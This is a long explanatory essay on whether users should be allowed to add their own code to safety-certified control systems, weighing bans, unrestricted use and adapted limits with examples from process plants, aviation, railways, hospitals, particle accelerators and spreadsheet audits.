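# User-written code in safety-certified control systems: forbidding it, leaving it unrestricted or adapting to it

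## What certification covers and what user-written code changes

Safety-certified control software runs equipment whose failure could injure or kill people, such as flight controls, chemical plants and insulin pumps. An independent body must examine and approve the software before it is used. The software's users, meaning the organisations and people that operate it, often want features the manufacturer did not provide, and many of them could write the code themselves. User-written code is any program, script or logic that a user adds to a certified system or connects to it. An organisation can forbid such code, leave it unrestricted, or adapt the system and its approval process to allow some of it safely.

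Suppose a company stores petrol in large tanks. One of its process engineers wants to add a script that reads a tank's level every few seconds, predicts when the tank will overflow, and closes the inlet valve if too little time remains. The prediction is one division:

time to overflow = (highest safe level − current level) ÷ rate of rise

If the safe limit is 9.0 m and the level is 8.4 m and rising 2 cm a minute, the tank will reach the limit in 30 minutes. If the valve takes two minutes to close, the engineer might have the script start closing it when five minutes remain. The script would be perhaps ten lines long. The tank already has a level gauge, a motorised valve and a controller wired to both, but a certifier approved that controller before the script existed.

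### What a certifier attests

One example is the PNOZmulti 2, a safety controller from the German manufacturer Pilz. TÜV SÜD's *EU-Type Examination Certificate* (2026) for this product "refers exclusively" to what Pilz presented for testing and to its technical documentation. A 23-page list gives the approved device version, firmware version and test reports for each safety module. TÜV SÜD revised the list on 2 June 2026, five weeks after issuing the certificate, to add one new version of one base module.

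The certified baseline is the exact combination of software, settings and hardware to which the safety evidence and the approval apply. Aviation authorities check this baseline closely. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's staff guidance, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), an inspector confirms before a certification flight test that the right software version is in the right unit, either by watching it being loaded or by checking the manufacturer's records of the loading.

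An approval also rests on a hazard analysis, a study of what can go wrong, how severe it would be and what would prevent it. For the tank, the analysis would cover a spill, a vapour cloud and a fire. *Functional safety*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes how process plants then assign the necessary risk reduction to safety instrumented systems or to other measures. Safety instrumented systems consist of sensors, logic and valves that detect a dangerous condition and bring the plant to a safe state. After assigning the risk reduction, plants specify, build, validate and periodically test these systems, and manage every modification to them.

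The hazard analysis determines the assurance level, which is how rigorously a piece of software must be developed and checked, given the worst harm its failure could cause. Aviation has levels A to E, with A the most demanding. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) explains that the level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how independent the people checking the work must be. Passenger entertainment is level E. Industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, and TÜV SÜD tested the Pilz controller "up to SIL 3". This is the highest level the controller can support, and running on it does not bring a badly designed overflow function up to SIL 3.

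Finally, evaluators of airborne software under DO-178C, the main aviation standard, look for evidence of traceability between requirements and source code and of predictable use of computing resources. The tank script would undermine this kind of evidence because no approved requirement corresponds to it, the hazard analysis did not cover a valve that closes in response to a forecast, and the script takes processor time that was assumed to be free in the original tests.

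Ferreira and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners about DO-178C and a computer security standard, describe the result of certification as a one-time snapshot. When a product changes, the developer and the evaluator analyse the impact and reuse evidence for the unaffected parts. For a major change, practitioners expect a complete recertification. The value of certification is disputed. One expert quoted in the study calls belief in the effectiveness of DO-178C "superstition, not science or engineering", while several interviewees, mostly from the security side, had seen products improve under evaluation. Whatever its value, the certification evidence covers the controller without the user-written script.

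### Who answers for what

The manufacturer is responsible for the design, the evidence and telling users how to operate the product safely. TÜV SÜD makes Pilz's user documentation a mandatory part of the certificate, so a plant that ignores the manual is using the product outside the terms of its approval. The certifier is responsible for the judgement that the evidence meets the standard. In aviation, the certifier is a public authority, which delegates part of the checking. For an industrial controller, it can be a private testing company.

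The user is responsible for the plant. TÜV SÜD's list has chapters for processors, expansion modules, pressure mats and accessories, but none for the logic that a plant engineer configures on them. For major-hazard sites, HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* requires the site operator to show in the safety report a direct link between the safety instrumented system and the hazard it protects against.

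An inspector would probably treat the script as a safety function, even though the engineer may think of it as a convenience. Under HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, the action of a system that nobody has yet risk-assessed counts as a safety function if the inspector can relate it to preventing an event that could reasonably be expected to cause serious injury, health effects or environmental damage. Closing a valve to stop petrol overflowing clearly meets this test. The company then needs competent people, a precise specification, independence between control and safety wherever reasonably practicable, periodic tests for hidden faults, and control over who can change the software.

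Those duties apply even where the function reduces risk by a factor of ten or less. But if the tank would overflow once in ten years without the script, and the company can accept an overflow only once in a thousand years, the script must reduce the risk by a factor of 100. BS EN 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, then applies, and the script needs its own safety integrity level.

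### What the code can express and how far it reaches

User-written code comes in very different strengths. The table orders it by what the user can express, from least to most.

| Kind of code | What the user supplies | A version for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A value | Alarm level: 8.7 m |
| Rule | A condition and a response from a fixed set | Above 8.7 m, sound the alarm |
| Function-block logic | Predefined blocks wired together | Level signal to rate-of-rise block to comparator to valve |
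| Script | Text with variables, calculations and loops | The ten-line overflow prediction |
| General-purpose program | Anything the computer can run | A forecasting service that also reads shipping schedules |

Items lower in the table are harder to check. A tester can try a setting across its whole range, and can often list every combination of a few rules. A script might loop forever on an input nobody thought of, and a general-purpose program can open network connections or load libraries that its author has never read. This is why some safety controllers accept only limited variability languages, which let users do little more than combine predefined functions.

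How much damage user-written code could do depends on its reach, which is everything it can read, change, delay or display, whether or not its author intended it to. Code that only reads data has the least reach, but a script that polls a busy controller too often can still slow it down.

The next kind of code displays data. KDAB's *Functional safety and HMI*, a vendor's white paper on operator screens, points out that even a monitoring device can have safety implications if it reports data wrongly and the operator acts on the error. Code that advises goes further by telling the operator what to do or when. HSE notes that alarm systems, which leave the action to a person, may in limited cases reduce risk so much that they count as safety instrumented systems. Code that actuates moves equipment without waiting for an operator to act.

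The tank script is short, but it operates a valve. If the level gauge sticks, the measured rate of rise falls to zero, the predicted time to overflow becomes infinite (or the division fails), and the valve stays open while the tank fills. If the gauge gives a false spike, the script shuts the valve in the middle of a delivery, and stopping the flow suddenly can send a pressure surge back along the pipe. Worse, if the script runs under an account that can command every valve on the controller, one mistyped identifier is enough to close the wrong one. There would be far less reason to check a forecasting program that works on a copy of last month's levels and whose output nobody uses to run the plant, even if it had fifty thousand lines and was far harder to check.

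Such requests also arise outside process plants, for example in air traffic control. Researchers at CENA, a French transport ministry centre that specialised in air traffic management, started with graphical interface toolkits and visual programming environments, and later worked on gesture recognition and augmented reality. As air traffic control took up more of their results, they noticed that some problems in designing future control systems resembled those they already had in interface programming. Two of these, transferring specifications and adapting user interfaces to local needs without reprogramming, were familiar from industry. The third, which they called more exotic, was defining an operational language for "programming" aircraft trajectories in complex airspace.

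CENA therefore joined EUD-NET, a European research network on end-user development, which studies how people who are not professional developers can create or change software. CENA gave the other laboratories real problems to validate their solutions on and contributed its own research. The project's record in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists air traffic control as an application area and covers user input ranging from writing software from scratch to modifying it while it runs.

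CENA's examples differ widely in what they can affect. A controller who rearranges a screen changes what the system displays. A trajectory language, even one with a tiny vocabulary, might direct aircraft, depending on which systems use its output. CENA treated all this as a programming problem and did not raise certification. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has since brought the two subjects closer by proposing to certify certain ground equipment for air traffic management, along with the organisations that design or produce it.

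### The three policies

Forbidding user-written code means that none of it runs on the certified system or connects to it. The petrol company rejects the script and either asks the manufacturer for the function or does without it.

Under an unrestricted policy, users may add code without prior limits or review, so the engineer can load the script this afternoon. The company still has its legal duties, and the HSE inspector can still ask for the specification and the test records.

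A system is adapted to user-written code when someone designs limits for that code and has them approved beforehand. Users may then add any code that stays within the limits. For the tank, the manufacturer might let scripts read levels and request the closure of one valve, while certified code decides whether to grant the request. The approval applies to the limits, so a new script that stays within them doesn't need its own. Approving a new version of the controller with a particular script inside would be ordinary recertification, which would have to be repeated for the next script.

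Several industries have arrangements for user-written code. The FAA defines user-modifiable software as software intended for the aircraft operator to modify without review by the certification authority, the airframe manufacturer or the equipment vendor. Spacecraft have on-board control procedures, which are replaceable scripts run by an interpreter inside the flight software.

Ferreira and colleagues found that both standards they studied leave out platforms and app markets, where end users combine components from different sources, and that current test-based methods of assurance suit these poorly. Nobody can test every combination that users might assemble, but testing a boundary is a much smaller task. TÜV SÜD already accepts that argument for hardware. Its list includes ordinary input, output and network modules marked as "no safety device", because testing proved that they do not interact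 with the fail-safe modules. An adapted policy needs a comparable demonstration for code.

Three everyday practices look like one or other of these policies and are easy to misfile.

Choosing among approved options is the mildest way for a user to change the software. In what the FAA calls option-selectable software, the user activates components, or combinations of components, that the manufacturer has already validated. The user writes nothing, so an organisation that forbids user-written code can still allow it. Choosing an option differs only slightly from the "setting" in the table. Picking one of three tested alarm levels is choosing an option, but entering an arbitrary number is the weakest kind of user-written code, and the FAA's definition of user-modifiable software includes changes to data.

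A manufacturer's update replaces one certified baseline with another, because the manufacturer wrote it and the certifier approved it. This is true even if the update changes the software a great deal or the user's own technician loads it. TÜV Rheinland's *Revision List* for a safety controller includes an approval entry even for "minor software updates", and Schneider Electric publishes which versions and hot fixes of its safety programming software are certified. For aircraft, the FAA asks for a process that keeps the installed configuration identical to the approved one.

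Whether a tool on a separate computer stays outside the certified system depends on how its output is used. This case causes the most confusion because the separation makes the tool seem to be outside. If the engineer runs the overflow prediction on an office laptop from an exported file, and nobody operates the plant by the result, the certified system is unaffected. If the laptop reads live levels and an operator closes valves based on its output, the script is connected to the system through a person and counts as code that advises. If the laptop can send commands, the script actuates, as it would on the controller. KDAB argues that code carrying data between parts of differing criticality deserves at least the scrutiny given to the most critical part. A ban that covers only code running on the controller would not cover scripts on the laptop.

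These definitions also apply to code written by an automated agent, which is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions and writes code with little step-by-step direction. An added tool is code that stays available after the task it was written for, so that people or agents can call it again. The overflow script becomes an added tool if it stays on the controller after the delivery that prompted it.

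## The case for forbidding user-written code, and what a ban leaves unsolved

The petrol company's simplest answer to its engineer is to refuse the script. The argument for refusing has four premises:

1. The safety evidence holds only for the certified baseline.
2. A user's code alters the baseline.
3. The user cannot reproduce the evidence for the altered system.
4. A fault in the altered system could cause severe harm.

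If all four hold, users should add no code.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, and the aircraft industry follows it. Rayrole, Faura and Gatti (2017), three engineers at the avionics manufacturer Thales, explain in *Reducing Certification Granularity to Increase Adaptability of Avionics Software* that a supplier must freeze all of the software's source code before delivering it to the company that integrates it into an aircraft. Adding any source code later restarts the software's certification.

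The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because manufacturers also alter baselines but, unlike users, have the means to renew the evidence. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes a maker of industrial control systems whose product, certified to SIL 2, has evolved since the 1980s and now has more than a million lines of code. Its engineers analyse every source code change before making it. They ask whether the problem is safety critical, how the change affects the system's general functions and which library items it touches. These analyses become a crucial part of the safety case, the argument for acceptable safety that the company presents to an external assessor. A plant engineer would normally have neither the source code nor the earlier analyses.

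Even manufacturers introduce defects when they change their software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software. Its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports that 192 of those 242 (79%) came from defects introduced by changes made after the software's first release. The figure is old, and it doesn't give the risk of a single change, since nobody counted the changes that caused no recall. MD+DI's *What's Behind Medtech's Recall Epidemic* includes a later count by the firm Blue Lynx Consulting, in which recalls tied to software change control rose 214% between 2010 and 2015, possibly from a small base. If professional teams with a legal duty to validate their changes still introduce defects, users without that discipline are unlikely to do better on changes of similar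 difficulty.

### Where the premises fail

The second premise fails if the user's code provably cannot affect any certified function. A forecast is an easy case if it runs on an office laptop and nobody uses it to run the plant. Code on the same computer as the certified software is harder to isolate, and Rayrole and colleagues propose a way to do it. Their programming language restricts the added code to its own declared variables, and a certified compiler calculates the longest time the code could take to run. When the system starts, a certified program called a container checks that the code fits the memory and time allotted to it.

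In an example from Rayrole and colleagues, the power supply to a rack of ten aircraft computers partly fails, and a certified application must shut some of them down using a rule written by the integrator. The rule stops computer 1 when the aircraft is on the ground, and every computer with a criticality rating below 5 when it is in the air. If the integrator typed "above 5" by mistake, the rule would select the most important computers to shut down while still staying within its memory and time limits. The container protects the certified application from interference, but the application acts on the rule's answer, and a wrong answer can do harm. Rayrole and colleagues therefore still have the added code certified, separately from the rest.

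The same rule is a counterexample to the third premise. A rating is an eight-bit number with 256 possible values, and the rule treats each computer separately, so 2,560 trials cover everything the rule can do in flight. A user could run them in an afternoon. The user may also be a better judge than the supplier of whether 5 is the right threshold, because the user, as integrator, knows which computers matter in a particular aircraft, and the supplier of a generic application may not.

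Few useful changes are this easy to check. The tank script is about as short, but its output depends on past readings from a gauge that can stick, and no comparable list of cases exists. Better tools may let users check more kinds of changes. *DesCert* (2022), from a research programme on cheaper certification, notes that proving an analysis tool sound is expensive but the cost is spread over every later use. A user with such a tool could produce some of the evidence without repeating the manufacturer's work.

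Whether the fourth premise holds depends on what the code can affect. It is true of a script that closes a valve, but not of one that changes the colours on a screen nobody uses for safety.

The argument is also missing the premise that refusing the code is safer than allowing it. Suppose, as before, that the tank would overflow once in ten years without the script. If the manufacturer takes eight and a half months to supply an approved version, the chance of an overflow during the wait is about 7%, unless the company finds another safeguard. A badly written script could be worse than that, but finding out requires comparing the two risks, and the four premises cover only one.

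### What a ban gives

A ban makes a controller's configuration easy to check. An inspector can compare the versions on the controller with those on the certificate, and any difference counts against the operator. Because no one has to judge whether a particular script is harmless, an audit requires less skill and leaves less room for dispute.

A ban also makes liability clearer. If the tank overflows and the controller runs only certified software, investigators can ask whether the design was faulty or the company misused it. If the controller also runs a user's script, the manufacturer can argue that the script took processor time or sent the wrong command, and investigators must settle that first. An operator that has to defend itself in court may value that clarity more than any feature the script would add.

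A ban also removes one route of attack. If a controller runs no user scripts, an intruder with an engineer's stolen password cannot load one that opens a valve. Attackers could still use the manufacturer's update channel or the ordinary commands that the engineer's account can send.

These reasons are strong where a fault could kill people and the system has no boundary to contain the added code. But they all hold only if users actually go without the code.

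### What re-approval costs

Under a ban, a user who needs a new function must pay for the change and wait for the manufacturer to make it. *DesCert* ranks certification as the part of developing safety-critical software that takes the most time and money. Public figures for the cost of a single change are scarce, but some are available from Europe's railways because they are upgrading their trains to newer versions of the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises a train's speed and movement.

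According to Railway Supply's *The cost of retrofitting trains with ETCS has doubled*, the price of upgrading a vehicle's equipment rose from €200,000 to €400,000 between 2018 and 2022, and certification can take up to four years. One reason for the rise is that national technical requirements differ, so a solution certified in one country may not be reusable in another.

Schuster and Mai report a good result in *Upgrade der ETCS On-board Unit auf einer Fahrzeugflotte in Österreich*. Siemens Mobility upgraded an existing on-board unit to a newer version of the ETCS specification in "just eight and a half months". This is the manufacturer's own account, and the company evidently considers that time short. Others in Austria have waited longer. In July 2026, the Austrian Court of Audit's *Swiftly putting a single European rail system on track* (2026) recorded that approvals for systems already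 converted were still pending.

Global Railway Review explains that a train with certified ETCS equipment can still fail to communicate with a particular stretch of track, so operators must run compatibility checks. These checks can delay a rollout for months, and no single body can rule when the parties disagree.

UNIFE (2026), the association of European rail suppliers, wants a faster process. It proposes that national safety authorities get at most three weeks to check whether an application is complete and three months to deliver their assessment. It also asks for one assessment to cover similar changes across many types of vehicle, so that authorities stop re-evaluating solutions they have already approved. UNIFE's members would gain from both proposals. But even if regulators adopted them, the assessment alone could take three months.

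These figures overstate what the petrol company would face for ten lines of code. A train-control upgrade can involve new hardware, test runs and several authorities, and some of the expense is unrelated to safety evidence. Rail Engineer's *ETCS more deliberations* describes the technical changes to London's Class 700 trains as relatively straightforward. The upgrade is difficult because the trains were supplied under a private finance deal, which makes the work a major commercial exercise. Under a ban, a user depends on the contract holder as well as the certificate holder.

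Small changes cost less to recertify. Practitioners told Ferreira and colleagues that regression testing, or rerunning old tests on the new version, helps them find what a change has affected and so which evidence is still valid. But they still complained about the cost and duration of recertification. An evaluation under Common Criteria, the computer security standard in that study, takes about a year on average, and some practitioners saw little value in a certificate that arrives after the product's useful life.

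Slow re-approval can also keep known defects in service. Ferreira and colleagues call it alarming that a vendor need not recertify a certified product that contains a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The vulnerable product keeps its certificate, while a repaired version needs an impact analysis. The operator may know how to limit the damage, but under a ban can only wait for the repaired version.

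A ban causes the most difficulty when users have needs that the designers did not foresee. Settings cannot meet these needs because, as Rayrole and colleagues point out, configuration data can tune only what the supplier anticipated in detail during development. The petrol company can move its alarm level from 8.7 m to 8.6 m, but it cannot replace the alarm with a forecast by changing a setting.

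### What users do instead

Users who cannot change a system often work around it. The best-documented cases come from hospitals. Nurses there scan a bar code on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine, and the system warns them if the two do not match the prescription. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006 for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). They observed and shadowed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at all five, sat in on staff meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of possible failures and examined a month of logs from four.

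A study of bar-code scanning for hospital medicines identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. Some nurses fixed copies of patients' bar codes to carts, doorjambs and their own belt rings so that they could scan a patient without going to the bed. Others scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet they gave. The causes included computer carts that did not fit through the doors of patients' rooms, and labels that reminded staff to scan the bar code but covered it.

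In the month of logs, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the 307,698 medicines they recorded and for 4.2% of the 142,203 patient identifications. They attributed 24,620 (77%) of the 31,772 medicine overrides to scans that failed without a more specific explanation, 5,062 to missing or unreadable bar codes, and only 35 to a procedure that was slower or harder than the alternative. The nurses chose these reasons themselves. Scanning a bar code on a doorjamb, for example, leaves a normal record, and Koppel and colleagues warn that overrides do not measure how often workarounds occur.

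The problem persisted as the technology matured. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) summarises a Norwegian study in which 44 nurses gave 884 medicines and departed from hospital policy in more than half of the observations. A review of qualitative research, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, lists limited flexibility and insufficient functionality among the design faults that hinder intended use. Workarounds occur with other technologies too. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* covers studies of them in electronic prescribing, health records and infusion pumps.

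The nurses wrote no code, so this evidence applies to a software ban only by analogy. It shows that trained people in a dangerous setting will depart from a safety procedure when it stops them from working. Some people with diabetes have gone further and written software to get around closed insulin devices.

Evidence from control rooms is thinner. One case comes from the US-led air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, where staff plan military flights and strikes. Major Eric Bow, who led a targeting team there, told Air Force Magazine that he used to spend most of his day copying material between PowerPoint slides and Excel documents, while colleagues passed on other information by phone or email. The article does not describe these files as forbidden or the centre's main system as safety-certified. The case does show that operations staff will build a missing function from office software,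 even for work in which a copying error could kill someone. The risk is considerable because spreadsheets often contain errors.

A ban on user-written code in the petrol company's controller could have the same effect. The engineer might export the tank levels to a spreadsheet and run the forecast there. If it works, the night shift may soon use it to decide when to close valves. The controller would still pass its audit, but the plant would depend on code that nobody has reviewed and that the hazard analysis does not mention.

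### Enforcement, faster change or permission

Defenders of a ban can accept all this evidence and draw the opposite conclusion. They can argue that because workarounds are dangerous, the organisation should enforce its rules or speed up official changes, and that permitting user-written code would only make the danger routine.

The first half of this reply is well supported. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues observed nurses giving 5,793 medicines in Dutch hospitals (*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, 2018). Nurses used workarounds in 66% of cases, and the odds of an error were about three times as high when they did (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). Most of the errors were omitted doses. The study was observational, so a hectic ward might have produced both the workarounds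 and the errors, but the association is too strong to assume that workarounds are harmless. The procedure they bypass is also valuable. In one year at four of the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, 23,828 alerts apparently led nurses to change what they were about to do.

Enforcement has limited effect because it doesn't fix the problems that lead people to use workarounds. A manager can forbid nurses to carry spare bar codes, but torn bar codes will still be unreadable. Koppel and colleagues concluded that repeating the rules or adding more might not reduce workarounds, and that with rare exceptions policy should be easier to follow than to evade. A manufacturer can enforce a software ban on the controller by blocking unapproved code altogether, but the ban then pushes users to run the forecast on a laptop or a sheet of paper, where enforcement works badly.

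The stronger part of the reply is to make official changes faster. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to the systems and to hospital policy reduced several workarounds, and one hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines. At Al Udeid, an official program called Raven took over the copying and cut 12 hours of work to three or four. Air Force Magazine reports that Raven was one of about six such programs at the centre, and that a Pentagon unit set up for the purpose had developed most of them within the previous year.

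That remedy suits needs that many users share and that someone will pay to meet. It helps less when a single depot has an unusual tank, because the manufacturer may give its request low priority for years. It also helps little when re-approval takes longer than the need lasts.

None of these studies compared a ban with permission, so they cannot show that allowing user-written code would be safer. They do show that a ban also creates safety risks, which an organisation should weigh before adopting one. These risks are easy to miss because a ban produces no record of how people work around it, and an engineer who keeps a forbidden forecast on a laptop has good reason not to mention it. The bar-code systems, by contrast, logged each override with the nurse's reason, and Koppel and colleagues used those reasons to decide where to look next.

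## Unrestricted user-written code: where it exists and what keeps it safe

People who cannot change a system often build what they need beside it, out of sight. An organisation could instead let them build it on the system itself, without prior limits or review. The case for this is that the people who run a plant know the work best, their needs change faster than suppliers can deliver, and many of the tools they want are too small and local for any supplier to build. With the overflow forecast, for example, the engineer knows how the tank fills, could write the script in an afternoon, and may be the only customer who asks for it.

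Users don't always know best. *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (Chambers and Hamill, 2008) describes a mid-sized international bank whose staff wrote spreadsheets, databases and reporting programs to fill gaps in its central systems. The queue for official IT work was so long that moving these tools into the central systems was mostly unrealistic in the short term. But some staff, who knew their own work but not everything the official software could do, put considerable manual effort into reports that the central systems could already produce.

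Particle accelerators use magnets and electric fields to steer and speed up beams of particles. Their operators write code for the live control system, even though the radiation and high voltages can injure people. That danger makes accelerators a harder test of unrestricted user-written code than a bank.

### Operators who build their own tools

In 2001, Jefferson Lab in Virginia ran its accelerator and several related plants through more than 50,000 control points. *Control System Design Philosophy for Effective Operations and Maintenance*, by Bickley and White, reports that machine operators did "a significant fraction" of the interface development. The developers who wrote a device's controls also supplied a screen for it, but that screen was often too detailed for running the whole machine. Operators started from it and built a simpler one that showed how the device fitted in with the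 rest. They used these screens to change machine settings as well as to read them.

The laboratory's rules for these screens mostly concerned appearance. For example, a light blue background marked a value the user could change, and dark blue marked one for display only. Software maintenance had a stricter procedure. The person making a change wrote a test plan that included the steps for installing and undoing the change, and a reviewer approved the plan or sent it back. Because the laboratory had few test facilities, it usually tried out new software on the operational machine, so it was important to be able to return quickly to the old version.

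Fermilab, near Chicago, gives its operators similar freedom. It is replacing its control system, ACNET, through a project called ACORN. Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* that operators often write scripts for repetitive tasks such as tuning the beam, and that more experienced operators develop whole applications. Accelerator physicists have scripts that tune large sets of magnets, so this code actuates, in the terms used for the tank.

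The researchers interviewed 15 operators, eight of whom were new enough to need supervision. All had a bachelor's degree in some branch of physics, and they averaged 2.32 years of experience in operations. One said operators need custom pages because they diagnose and solve unusual problems differently almost every time. Some experiments also change their beam requirements as often as weekly. If each new tool had to wait eight and a half months, as the Austrian train upgrade did, an experiment on a weekly cycle could change its requirements more than thirty times before the first tool arrived.

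Review of this code seems to depend largely on its author. By custom, whoever develops a script owns it and should maintain it. Hill and colleagues recommend that Fermilab keep custom pages but make quality control and review mandatory. They also suggest an application to assure script quality across the complex, which implies that the laboratory doesn't have one yet.

### The interlock beneath the code

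Even a badly written script at Fermilab should not be able to irradiate anyone, because a separate Radiation Safety Interlock System protects people. The system has "permit authority", meaning that equipment can run only while the interlock allows it. If radiation in a service building is high, the interlock keeps everyone out. If people are inside, it prevents the main control room from operating the equipment. Operators' scripts also work through the control system, so the interlock should block a script's command as well as a person's. Specialists maintain the safety sensors, and the interlocks group can override the control room's access to some systems.

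There is less evidence on how equipment is protected. Accelerators commonly also have a machine protection system, which shuts off the beam before it can damage hardware. Hill and colleagues mention this kind of protection only in passing, for instance when they note that a rising temperature in an accelerating cavity can trip an interlock. They include keeping the machines within their specifications among the operators' duties. Bickley and White's account of Jefferson Lab covers displays, logbooks and software changes, but not its safety systems.

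At Fermilab, then, user-written code is unrestricted only inside the ordinary control system. Limits were designed in advance, as under an adapted policy, but they apply to what the equipment may do. The code can still read, change or delay anything else its author can access. Aircraft and spacecraft go further by confining the code with formal protection mechanisms.

The protection also has gaps. Staff often bypass interlocks during beam studies, which are scheduled sessions for trying unusual settings. Hill and colleagues don't specify which interlocks, and bypassing one that protects equipment is much less serious than bypassing one that protects people. Still, a script that was safe on an ordinary day may have less protection during a study than its author assumed. Operators also bypass alarms to suit particular experiments and have to remember which ones. One operator forgot a bypass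 and realised only after noticing the system behaving irregularly.

Operators using the control system frequently adjust the same machine at the same time without realising it, which mostly wastes time. A script could interfere with an operator in the same way, and this would not trigger the radiation interlock.

### How often unchecked code is wrong

Neither laboratory's account gives an error rate for the operators' code. Researchers have studied spreadsheets far more closely, and the comparison is fair because most people who build spreadsheets are not programmers and write formulas that others rely on.

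Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, collected intensive audits of working spreadsheets, most of them by commercial firms that spent several days on each file. The auditors found errors in 94% of the files. His earlier review, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), gives only 24%, but most of its older audits used methods unlikely to catch even half the errors. In its most recent audits, auditors found errors in at least 86% of files. Outside Panko's reviews, *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) covers an audit of company workbooks, and Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) report two audits of their own in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*.

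| Audits | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, intensive audits | 85 | 94% | 1.2% to 2.5% of cells, in three files |
| *Spreadsheet Errors*, seven field audits | 367 | 24% | 1.1% to 2.5% of cells, where measured |
| *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* | 78 | – | 3.03% of non-empty cells |
| Powell and colleagues, first audit | 50 | – | 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells |
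| Powell and colleagues, second audit | 25 | 64% | – |

These rates are hard to compare because the auditors defined errors differently and put in different amounts of effort. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that the inspectors in the 50-file audit spent an average of 3.25 hours per file and may have missed errors that software cannot find. The samples could also be biased in either direction. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) notes that auditors may pick files that already look suspicious, or files so useful that their owners have checked them more than usual. Even so, Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, still put the usual cell error rate at roughly 1% to 5%.

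Professional programmers are not much more accurate than spreadsheet developers when they first write something. Panko cites around 10,000 code inspections in industry, which found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. In laboratory studies, 967 people working alone on spreadsheets made errors in 3.9% of cells. The main difference is that software companies then inspect code in teams and test it, whereas most of the spreadsheet developers Powell and colleagues interviewed did no testing as such.

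Small error rates add up quickly. If each formula has a probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, then

chance that all n formulas are correct = (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate, the chance that all 100 formulas in a file are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the file probably contains at least one error. At the laboratory rate of 3.9%, the chance falls to about 2%. A script the size of the ten-line tank script, at 1% per line, has about a 90% chance of being correct.

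Errors are not independent, because people copy formulas. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes an audit in which a single mistake affected about ten cells on average. Suppose the 100 formulas are ten distinct ones, each copied without error into ten cells. If each distinct formula has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole file is correct is about 90%, not 37%. The calculation should therefore count distinct formulas, although a mistake in one will appear in ten cells.

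Checking spreadsheets for errors helps less than most people expect. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors. If 1% of formulas are wrong, an inspector who corrects 60% of the errors would reduce that to 0.4%, and the chance that 100 independent formulas are all correct would rise from 37% to 67%. A second inspector who missed errors independently of the first would raise it to 85%. In practice the gain would be smaller, since inspectors tend to miss the same difficult errors. In one of the studies Panko cites, experienced developers inspected a spreadsheet with 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest errors, and nobody found all 14.

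### Why many errors do no harm at first

Powell and colleagues make the best case that spreadsheet errors matter less than they seem to. For their second audit, they took one spreadsheet from each of 25 volunteers in five organisations and discussed every suspected error with its developer. They then corrected the real errors and measured how much the results changed. They confirmed 117 errors in 16 of the files. Of these, 47 had no effect on any result. Among the 66 others for which they could calculate a percentage change, 47 changed the result by less than 10%. One small consulting company had no errors in any of its five files. The researchers concluded that devastating errors are rare, though the largest error they found was over $110 million.

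Some developers already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but had seen that it gave the right answer. Leaving such a formula alone can be sensible in a file that will be used only briefly. It is riskier in code that stays in use, because many of the harmless errors were formulas that pointed to the wrong cell, which happened to contain the same number as the right one. The answer would be wrong once someone changed only one of the two numbers.

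The tank script could have the same fault. Suppose the engineer copies it to a second tank but forgets to change where it reads the safe limit. Both limits are 9.0 m, so the script works. A year later the company lowers the second tank's limit to 8.6 m. With the level rising at 2 cm a minute, the script should now start to close the valve at 8.5 m, but it still waits until 8.9 m.

### Code without an owner

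Faults like this are harder to catch once the author has left. At Fermilab it is unclear who takes over a script when its owner leaves the control room. Some scripts are abandoned, and later operators write similar ones without knowing about them. Obsolete programs also clutter the menus that operators use every day.

Hill and colleagues suggest that the new system could track scripts that have no owner, or that nobody has used for a period such as six months, and withdraw them automatically. This would reduce the clutter, but lack of use is a poor reason to withdraw a script written for a rare fault, and the operators might not discover that it has gone until they need it.

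The bank had a similar problem with tools that were still in use. Chambers and Hamill found several highly critical applications that no manager had listed as theirs, because nobody felt they owned them. A register of user-built applications helps only if someone accepts responsibility for each entry.

Knowledge about how to use the code can disappear too. In 2026, the organisers of the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race, ran it about 37 metres short of its advertised 2,400 because of an old error in a spreadsheet of starting positions. According to Thorne and Collins, experienced staff had known to correct the listed position informally, but after those staff left, their successors used the spreadsheet as it stood.

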